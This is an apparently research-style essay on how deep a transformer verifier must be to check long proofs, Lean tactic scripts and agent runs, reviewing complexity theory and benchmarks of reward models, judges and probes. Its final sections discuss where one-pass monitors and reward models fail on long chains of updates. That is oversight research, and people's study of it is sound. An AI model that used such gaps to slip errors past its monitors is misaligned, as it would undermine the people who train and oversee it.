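Loop invariants turn a question about an execution into a question about a proof. How much state tracking a proof requires depends on what its author writes down. Here each line states a formula and cites the lines it follows from:

1. A implies B (premise)
2. B implies C (premise)
3. A (premise)
4. B (from 1 and 3)
5. C (from 2 and 4)

To check line 5, a verifier fetches lines 2 and 4 and confirms that they have the forms "B implies C" and "B". It doesn't have to know whether line 4 is correct, because it checks that line at the same time from another position. The proof is valid if every line passes, so a chain of 5,000 such lines needs no more depth than a chain of five, provided the lines don't get longer.

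Many proof systems also let an author start a subproof by making a temporary assumption, and end it by dropping that assumption. Later lines outside the subproof may not cite lines inside it, so the verifier has to match the start and end of each subproof, like opening and closing brackets. This takes counting, which threshold gates can do in constant depth.

Checking a single line of a proof can be NC1-hard. The line might assert that a Boolean formula, built from AND, OR and NOT, is true for given values of its variables, and Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete. The relevant length is then the size of the formula, not the number of lines in the proof.

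Nesting depth is a poor measure of how hard a formula is to evaluate. In (((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 1), each operation acts on the result of the one before. AND 0 sets the result to 0, OR 1 sets it to 1, and AND 1 and OR 0 leave it unchanged. The last operation here that sets the result is OR 1, so the formula is true. Looking for the last such operation also works for a thousand nested operations of this kind.

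A balanced formula, in which every operation combines two parts of equal size, has no such shortcut. A balanced formula with 1,024 values at the bottom has ten levels, which a model can evaluate one after another.

For formulas in between, a standard method picks a part that contains between a third and two thirds of the formula. A circuit evaluates this part and, at the same time, evaluates the rest twice, once for each value the part might have. It then keeps the result that matches the part's actual value. Each cut shrinks the pieces to at most two thirds of their previous size, so a formula with 1,000 values takes about 17 rounds of cutting, however it is nested.

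Theorem statements are short in comparison. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured the length of statements in libraries written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The median statement has 31 to 35 tokens in human-written libraries and 44 to 49 in AI-written ones. A balanced Boolean formula of that length would have at most six levels, though these statements are rarely plain Boolean formulas.

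### What a tactic script leaves out

People and models usually write Lean proofs as tactic scripts. A tactic is a command that changes the list of goals still to prove, and the script contains the commands but not the goals. To check whether the tenth command works, a reader has to know which goals remain after the first nine.

Goals can replace the five balls. Lean's `rotate_left` command moves the first goal to the end of the list, and the `swap` command in Mathlib, Lean's main library, exchanges the first two. Suppose a script has split a theorem into goals 1 to 5 and continues with `swap`, `rotate_left`, `swap`. The order becomes 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, then 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, then 3, 1, 4, 5, 2. If the next command can prove only goal 3, it succeeds here but would fail after most other sequences. These two commands can produce every arrangement of five goals, so checking such scripts is NC1-hard.

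Long scripts of this kind appear to be rare. Asher and Pellegrino counted 4.6 to 8.5 tactic steps per declaration in three human-written libraries and 6.8 to 15.8 in four AI-written ones. They also counted inline claims, which are intermediate facts that a proof states and proves along the way. On average, AI-written proofs contain one every 5 to 8 steps and human-written proofs one every 12 to 17.

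The longer proofs may therefore have shorter hidden stretches. An inline claim gives the verifier a formula it can use without reconstructing how the proof reached it, though it doesn't print the whole list of goals.

Many of these claims contribute little to the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Claims that lengthen a proof can still make it easier to check.

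Counting steps also understates the work. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation, meaning tactics that search for a proof or simplify a formula. Such a tactic is a single word in the script but may run thousands of operations. A verifier that reads only the script has to predict whether each tactic will succeed, and no fixed table gives the result of combining any two of them.

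The same problem occurs in Verus, a tool that checks code in the Rust programming language. An automatic solver fills in whatever the author omits. On the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), human experts added a median of 9 lines of proof and the model added a median of 24. The model often guessed which facts the solver needed and let the solver decide.

### The length of machine-written proofs

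Proofs about whole programs are longer than typical library proofs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports 1,054 accepted proof files with a median of 104 lines, including comments, supporting lemmas and loop invariants. The longest has 1,167 lines, for a 55-line Rust program. Most of the work in that proof is relating two executions of the program through six loop components.

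Some generated proofs are far longer. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) covers proofs about semigroups, which are sets with an associative operation. For the 445 semigroups that have their own generated proof, the median length is 334 lines, but the mean is 7,227, and nine proofs exceed 100,000 lines. The longest has 333,557 lines, and Lean took a day to build it. Proofs that agents wrote for whole families of semigroups were much shorter, with a median of 170 lines, because they could share parts.

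Proofs in ordinary language have fewer but larger steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 solutions by language models to difficult mathematics problems, with 1,860 steps in total, or about nine per solution.

The next table treats every step or line as an update that depends on the one before, and applies the formula with four layers per doubling. This greatly overstates how hard most lines are to check and understates how hard proof steps are to combine, so the layer counts only give a sense of scale.

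| Documents | Length | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written Lean libraries | 4.6–8.5 steps | 17–21 |
| AI-written Lean libraries | 6.8–15.8 steps | 17–21 |
| Solutions in *Hard2Verify* | 9 steps | 21 |
| Proofs about code, median | 104 lines | 33 |
| Proofs about code, longest | 1,167 lines | 49 |
| Semigroup proofs, median | 334 lines | 41 |
| Semigroup proofs, longest | 333,557 lines | 81 |

Only the proof in the last row needs more than 80 layers, and it needs just one more. At ten tokens per line, that proof would also have more than three million tokens, so few models could read it all at once. An 80-layer model has enough layers for every other row, even if no line can be checked on its own. A 32-layer model is one layer short for the median proof about code, and the distinction between stated and hidden steps begins to matter at that point.

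Lean's checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, so a language model is most useful as a verifier when running Lean takes too long or when the proof is in ordinary language. Proofs in ordinary language have few steps, and a reader can often check a step against the statements just before it. Depth therefore probably does not limit the graders people use for these proofs.

### Does grading get harder with length?

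There is little evidence on this question. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on tasks that include checking formal proofs in a simple notation. They kept the problems short, typically a few pages, so that a lack of space couldn't explain the failures. Many of the models reason in writing before they answer, so the results aren't evidence about single-pass verifiers.

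The same researchers observed that, in writing proofs, models often make local errors that they recognise when shown the same inference in isolation. The models can evidently check the individual line, but something about the surrounding proof interferes.

*Geometry of Reason* (2026) comes closer to testing a fixed-depth verifier. It classifies proofs as valid or invalid by a numerical measure taken from layer 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rather than by asking the model for a verdict. The table gives the accuracy for five groups of about 91 proofs each.

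| Tokens in the proof | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | 97.8% |
| 50–100 | 93.4% |
| 100–200 | 91.1% |
| 200–400 | 95.6% |
| Over 400 | 92.3% |

The standard error is up to three points per group, so there is no clear trend after the shortest proofs. But a measure like this could reflect how valid proofs typically look rather than a check of each step. Proofs of a few hundred tokens are also short for this subject.

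Comparing graders on short and long solutions is also difficult because much else changes with length. In *Hard2Verify*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions with the most steps, and only 4 of its 72 were entirely correct, so a grader that rejected all long solutions would do well on this set. Errors in all three models' solutions tended to come in the middle, after a few correct steps, so length also affects how much text precedes the first error.

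*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a second difficulty, which arises when a model tries an approach that fails, starts again and ends with a correct proof. Human graders judge the final argument, but the automatic grader counted the abandoned attempt against the solution and could mark it close to zero. Solutions with a false start are longer, so accuracy appears to fall with length even though no chain of updates got longer.

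The quality of the solution also affects how accurately it is graded. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the grader in the same study overrated weak proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points out of 7, by 1.7 points on average. If the longer solutions in a test set are also the weaker ones, errors caused by weakness will seem to be caused by length.

A cleaner experiment would plant the same error in short and long versions of one proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed most of the method. They took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and inserted errors that should lose a known number of points. This gave them 48 solutions with grades checked by two experts. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the expert grades as well as the experts agreed with each other. To isolate the effect of length, one could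 add correct, relevant steps before the planted error and see whether the model still finds it. One would also have to stop the models from reasoning in writing, which Ospanov and colleagues mostly allowed.

### Checks that a scan can't shorten

Some checks are probably beyond even a verifier whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The standard example is circuit evaluation, computing the output of a Boolean circuit from its inputs. It is P-complete, so every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it. Most researchers believe that some of these problems have no fast parallel solution, and if so, circuit evaluation has none either.

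Unlike a formula, a circuit can use an intermediate result more than once. Turning a circuit into a formula requires copying each result wherever it is used, and each copy includes copies of the earlier results it depends on. If every line of a 1,000-line program combines the values from the two lines before it, the length of the corresponding formula is a number with more than 200 digits. Combining the formula's parts in pairs would take about 700 rounds, which is not much better than the 1,000 steps needed to run the program.

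A scan still works for that program, because only the last two values matter at any time, and the scan can treat their four possible combinations as the state. With ten values in use there are 1,024 states, and the construction of Liu and colleagues needs a feedforward width of about a million. With 20, the width is about a trillion. If any line can refer back to any earlier one, the state includes everything computed so far, and a scan is impractical. The remaining general method is to compute the circuit level by level. Even on the generous assumption of one level per layer, a 32-layer model would compute only 32 levels.

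A function with a few hundred assignments, each combining earlier variables, already has the form of a circuit, even without loops or tricks. Few real functions have long chains of such assignments throughout, but the figures of 64 and 262,144 updates don't apply to those that do.

Proofs with missing steps can raise the same problem. If every rule has a single premise, such as "A implies B", then checking whether a conclusion follows means finding a path, and a transformer with enough blank tokens needs only about two layers per doubling. If rules can have two premises, such as "A and B together imply C", the question becomes P-complete. A proof that states every intermediate conclusion avoids this, since the verifier doesn't have to find them.

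Merrill and colleagues also list solving linear equations as P-complete, which holds if the solution cannot contain negative numbers. Without that restriction, circuits can solve them with depth proportional to the square of log n, which grows faster than the depth a scan needs but far more slowly than the number of equations. For 1,000 unknowns, log n is about 10 and its square is about 100.

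## Which verifiers in use are bound by their depth

The layer counts so far apply only to verifiers of fixed depth. Many verifiers in use do not have fixed depth, and a reader often cannot tell from the name whether one does.

Reward models score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A sequence classifier has an extra output layer that turns the model's final vector into a number, so its depth is fixed. A generative reward model writes its score or ranking as text and can reason first. Models that output a numerical score don't always do so in a single pass. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes generative models that write a critique before the number.

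Safety classifiers also come in both kinds. Meta's Llama Guard begins its answer with the word "safe" or "unsafe", while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a label.

| Verifier | How it reaches a verdict | Is its depth fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Turns the final vector into a score | Yes |
| Probe | Classifies vectors from inside another model | Yes, unless that model has reasoned in writing |
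| Safety classifier | Gives a label or a probability | Yes, if it answers at once |
| Judge told to reply with a label | Writes the label as its first token | Yes, if it has no hidden reasoning |
| Reasoning judge | Writes its reasoning, then a verdict | No |
| Verifier with tools | Runs code, tests or a proof checker | No |

### How written reasoning adds depth

A model's last layer determines each new token, which then enters the first layer. Every token the model writes therefore gives it another run through all its layers, which can build on the previous runs. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, this is the only way a result from a deep layer can get back to a shallow one in a standard transformer.

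In the ball problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. To write the next arrangement, it finds the last one it wrote and the next swap in the list, and applies that swap. This takes the same few layers however long the list is.

Each token can pass on at most about 17 bits of information with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An arrangement of five balls needs only seven bits, but an arbitrary chessboard needs 237, so the model would have to spread it over at least 15 tokens.

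Writing a few tokens is not enough for a verifier to do these checks at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes on the order of log n tokens still solves only problems in TC0. This is because a vocabulary of V tokens allows only n^(log2 V) texts of log2 n tokens. That number is polynomial in n, so a constant-depth circuit can try all the texts at once. For each text, it checks in parallel whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. If the model always picks its most likely token, exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the verdict at the end of that text.

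By contrast, a number of tokens proportional to n is enough for S5, because the model can then write down every state. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the number of tokens needed must grow faster than log n.

This theorem doesn't give a failure length either. For 1,000 updates, log2 n is about ten, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 texts, far too many for any real circuit to check. At practical lengths, writing a few tokens can help a lot. With four layers per doubling, a 32-layer model can compose 64 permutations in one pass. If it writes down the result, it can combine it with another 63 permutations in the next pass. Sixteen written tokens would cover 1,009 updates, if the model needs no extra layers to pick out the right block. Without writing, 1,000 updates would take 45 layers.

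### Judges with and without written reasoning

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge long records of agents at work. The benchmark has 1,000 runs in which agents used tools such as search engines. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and the models had to label the same steps. One score was how often a model identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none.

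Four commercial models did this with and without written reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added to this score. The step counts and means are calculated from the published results.

| Tasks | Steps per run | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked questions) | 4 | +0.4 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
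| GAIA (web research) | 7 | +12.0 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +4.4 | +5.3 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 10 | +23.2 | +4.4 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +5.1 |
| τ²-Bench (long conversations) | 14 | +7.6 | +8.0 | +16.4 | −2.8 | +7.3 |
| All | 9 | +10.8 | +4.4 | +5.6 | −0.8 | +5.0 |

The mean gain from reasoning is smallest on the shortest runs and largest on the longest. A shortage of sequential steps would produce this pattern, but the evidence for that explanation is weak because the four sets differ in much more than length, and GPT-5.2 did worse with reasoning on the two sets with the longest runs. Fan and colleagues suspect that current reasoning models may be better suited to complex single questions than to long dialogues. Even without reasoning, a model writes a label for every step and can read its earlier labels, so this isn't strictly a single-pass test. Runs of 14 steps are also short compared with the 64 updates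 that 32 layers can handle.

Huang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, with an average length of about 6,000 tokens. Most sequence classifiers preferred the right solution around 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 90.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is critical for this task and that classifiers can rely only on statistical features.

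Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. The best classifier, which has only three billion parameters, scored 78.7%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 78.4%. The generative models also had an advantage because they saw both solutions together, whereas a classifier scores each one separately. When Gemini scored the solutions separately, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, partly because ties counted as errors.

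In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues planted false or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o generally became less accurate as the answers grew longer, while the accuracy of the classifier they tested depended less on length. Noticing such a statement doesn't require state tracking, so the experiment didn't test how either model handles a long series of updates.

Other comparisons suggest that reasoning helps judges whatever the length of the input. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning improved accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. Giving a judge seven worked examples instead improved it by 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as reasoning. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, larger models had less room to improve because they already judged better without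 reasoning.

Accuracy does not always fall as the text gets longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets and found that the effect of length depended on the dataset. *LongRM* (2025) found a sharp drop, and every reward model it tested scored below 50% once the context reached 4,000 tokens. But it lists wrongly formatted answers among the failures, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, whereas a model limited only by its depth could still guess between two answers and be right half the time.

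### Models whose depth grows with the input

A looped transformer can also gain depth, without writing anything, by repeating its block of layers more times for longer inputs. If the number of repetitions is fixed, it is a fixed-depth transformer.

Looping layers takes far fewer sequential steps than writing out every state. To compose 1,000 updates, each given as one token, Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction runs 89 layers in sequence, while a 32-layer model that writes down every state runs about 32,000. Total computation differs much less, because each looped layer processes all 1,000 positions at once, while the writing model processes its written tokens one at a time. The looped model computes about 89,000 layer outputs, and the writing model about 64,000. Looping would therefore suit a verifier that has to answer quickly, but the looped models that He and Wu trained failed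 on strings much longer than those in their training data.

In *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the scan into the model. A small transformer merges neighbouring parts of the input in a tree, using the same weights at every level, and a second one makes predictions from the merged result. They trained this model on S5 sequences of 4 to 18 permutations, with 100,000 sequences for each length, and tested it on sequences of up to 180. Its error rate stayed very low beyond 160 permutations. A 12-layer GPT-2 and a 48-layer Mamba model trained on the same data failed at much shorter lengths.

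A likely reason for this difference is that the merging transformer learns one merging operation and can reuse it at any length, whereas GPT-2 has to learn separate weights for each layer. Extra depth probably doesn't explain it, because the merging transformer has only one layer, and at these lengths no result depends on more than about a dozen merges in sequence, which is close to GPT-2's depth.

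Yau and colleagues also trained such models on ordinary text. With 256-token chunks, the model predicted text almost as well as GPT-2 (perplexity 22.45 against 22.28, where lower is better). But the S5 model merged single permutations, so these experiments don't show that one model can both track S5 and predict text well. Any tracking inside a 256-token chunk would still depend on a fixed number of layers.

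The log-depth recurrent unit in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) is closer to a verifier. It runs a scan with a learned merging operation, then classifies the whole input from the resulting vector. Pert and colleagues trained it on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. It got every answer right on 18 of 21 regular languages. On the other three, it got at least 99.9% right after training on longer strings. The tasks included parity but not the word problem of S5 or A5.

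The merging operation has to be learnable as well as associative. Vector addition is associative, but a version of the unit that used it scored 32.6% on modular arithmetic, while the full unit scored 100%. One reason may be that a sum loses the order of the symbols.

Recurrent layers keep a state and update it at every token, and the kind of update determines whether they can track permutations. Mamba multiplies each coordinate of its state by a separate factor, so it can't exchange two coordinates. DeltaNet multiplies the state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ. The layer computes the vector k and the number β from the current token. If k has 1/√2 in the first place, −1/√2 in the second and zeros elsewhere, then β = 2 makes this matrix exchange the first two coordinates. One layer can then follow a list of swaps of any length. If β can't exceed 1, the layer can average the two coordinates but not exchange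 them.

Some released models use layers of this type. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, is a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet layers and attention. Whether it can track swaps also depends on the allowed range of β and on training. The S5 experiments described here used small models trained for the task, not a large released hybrid. In tests by Pert and colleagues, a small Gated DeltaNet scored 53.4% on parity, barely better than guessing.

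Some recurrent models lose their extra depth when they read a prompt in one parallel pass. The LIFT architecture from *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* feeds a summary of the model's output back into its first layer. A two-layer version trained on sequences of up to 16 permutations was right 96% of the time on sequences of 32 and 65% of the time on sequences of 64. Reading with feedback is sequential and slow, so the language models built on LIFT can also read a prompt in parallel without it. A verifier that reads a submission in parallel and answers at once has no more depth than an ordinary transformer.

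### Submissions that state their intermediate results

The submission can also include the intermediate results that the verifier doesn't write out, as a game record does when it prints the board at intervals. A one-pass verifier can then check all the stretches between these results in parallel, and needs only enough layers for the longest stretch. If an intermediate result is false, at least one stretch will fail the check.

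*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are correct. The score of a whole solution is the product of its step scores. Training examples for verifiers that score each step usually stop at the first wrong step, after which the earlier steps are no longer all correct.

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, long solutions get lower scores even if every step looks fine. At 0.99 per step, a solution with nine steps gets 0.91, while one with 104 steps gets 0.35. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate probabilities, but a threshold chosen for short solutions would reject many correct long ones.

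Dividing a solution into steps doesn't reduce the depth needed to check it unless the steps include enough of their results. The step "swap the second and fourth entries" omits the resulting list, just as a tactic in a Lean script omits the resulting proof state.

### Whether the limit matters in practice

One argument that the limit hardly matters is that developers don't have to give hard checks to one-pass scorers. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a shift in research from scalar reward models to models that reason explicitly and at increasing length. Tools can also spare a verifier from following the updates at all, since it can check whether an agent changed a file correctly by reading the file.

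Two studies of agents support this view. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge that read the whole record of each run became much less accurate as agents took more steps, while a verifier that could also inspect the final state of the environment remained stable. *ARE* (2025) compared two verifiers with human labels on 450 runs. Its own verifier, which doesn't rely on a language model alone, reached an agreement of 0.98 with the labels. A language model that only read the actions and criteria reached 0.72, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successful. Neither study isolates depth as the cause, but both show that a verifier can avoid the problem in practice by doing more than having a language model read the run.

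Tools aren't available for every check, and long records remain difficult even with methods designed for them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that existing methods found the step that caused an agent to fail in 35–50% of short runs but in fewer than 15% of long ones. The paper's new method found it in just over 20% of the longest runs. Some of the decline with length occurs because longer runs have more steps, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

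The limit could matter in practice because many outputs need scores, which favors verifiers that use little compute. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning need a score for every answer the model samples, and a monitor may have to read every output. A scalar reward model gives its score in one pass. A probe uses even less compute if it reads vectors that the monitored model has already computed. If such verifiers produce most of the scores and can't follow a long chain of updates, training can reward answers with a wrong late step as much as correct ones. A reasoning judge that checks only a small sample might not correct this.

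Reasoning adds the least computation, relative to reading the input, when inputs are long, which is also when the depth limit is most likely to matter. Reading 1,000 swaps takes about 6,000 tokens. If the model can name an arrangement with a single token, writing down the arrangement after each swap adds 1,000 tokens and increases the computation by about a sixth. For a 200-token answer, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning would multiply the computation by six. Writing is still much slower than reading because the model has to produce the tokens one after another, and this delay may rule out written reasoning for a monitor that must act immediately.

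None of these studies measures how much grading each kind of verifier does. Of the 22 leading models listed in *Long-form RewardBench*, 16 are sequence classifiers, but this doesn't show what share of verdicts such classifiers give. To settle the question, developers would have to publish how many verdicts each kind of verifier gives during training and monitoring, how often a one-pass scorer passes a case on to a reasoning judge or a tool, and how many of the remaining cases contain long chains of updates without stated intermediate results. The depth limit would matter only for those chains, even if one-pass scorers gave 99% of all verdicts.
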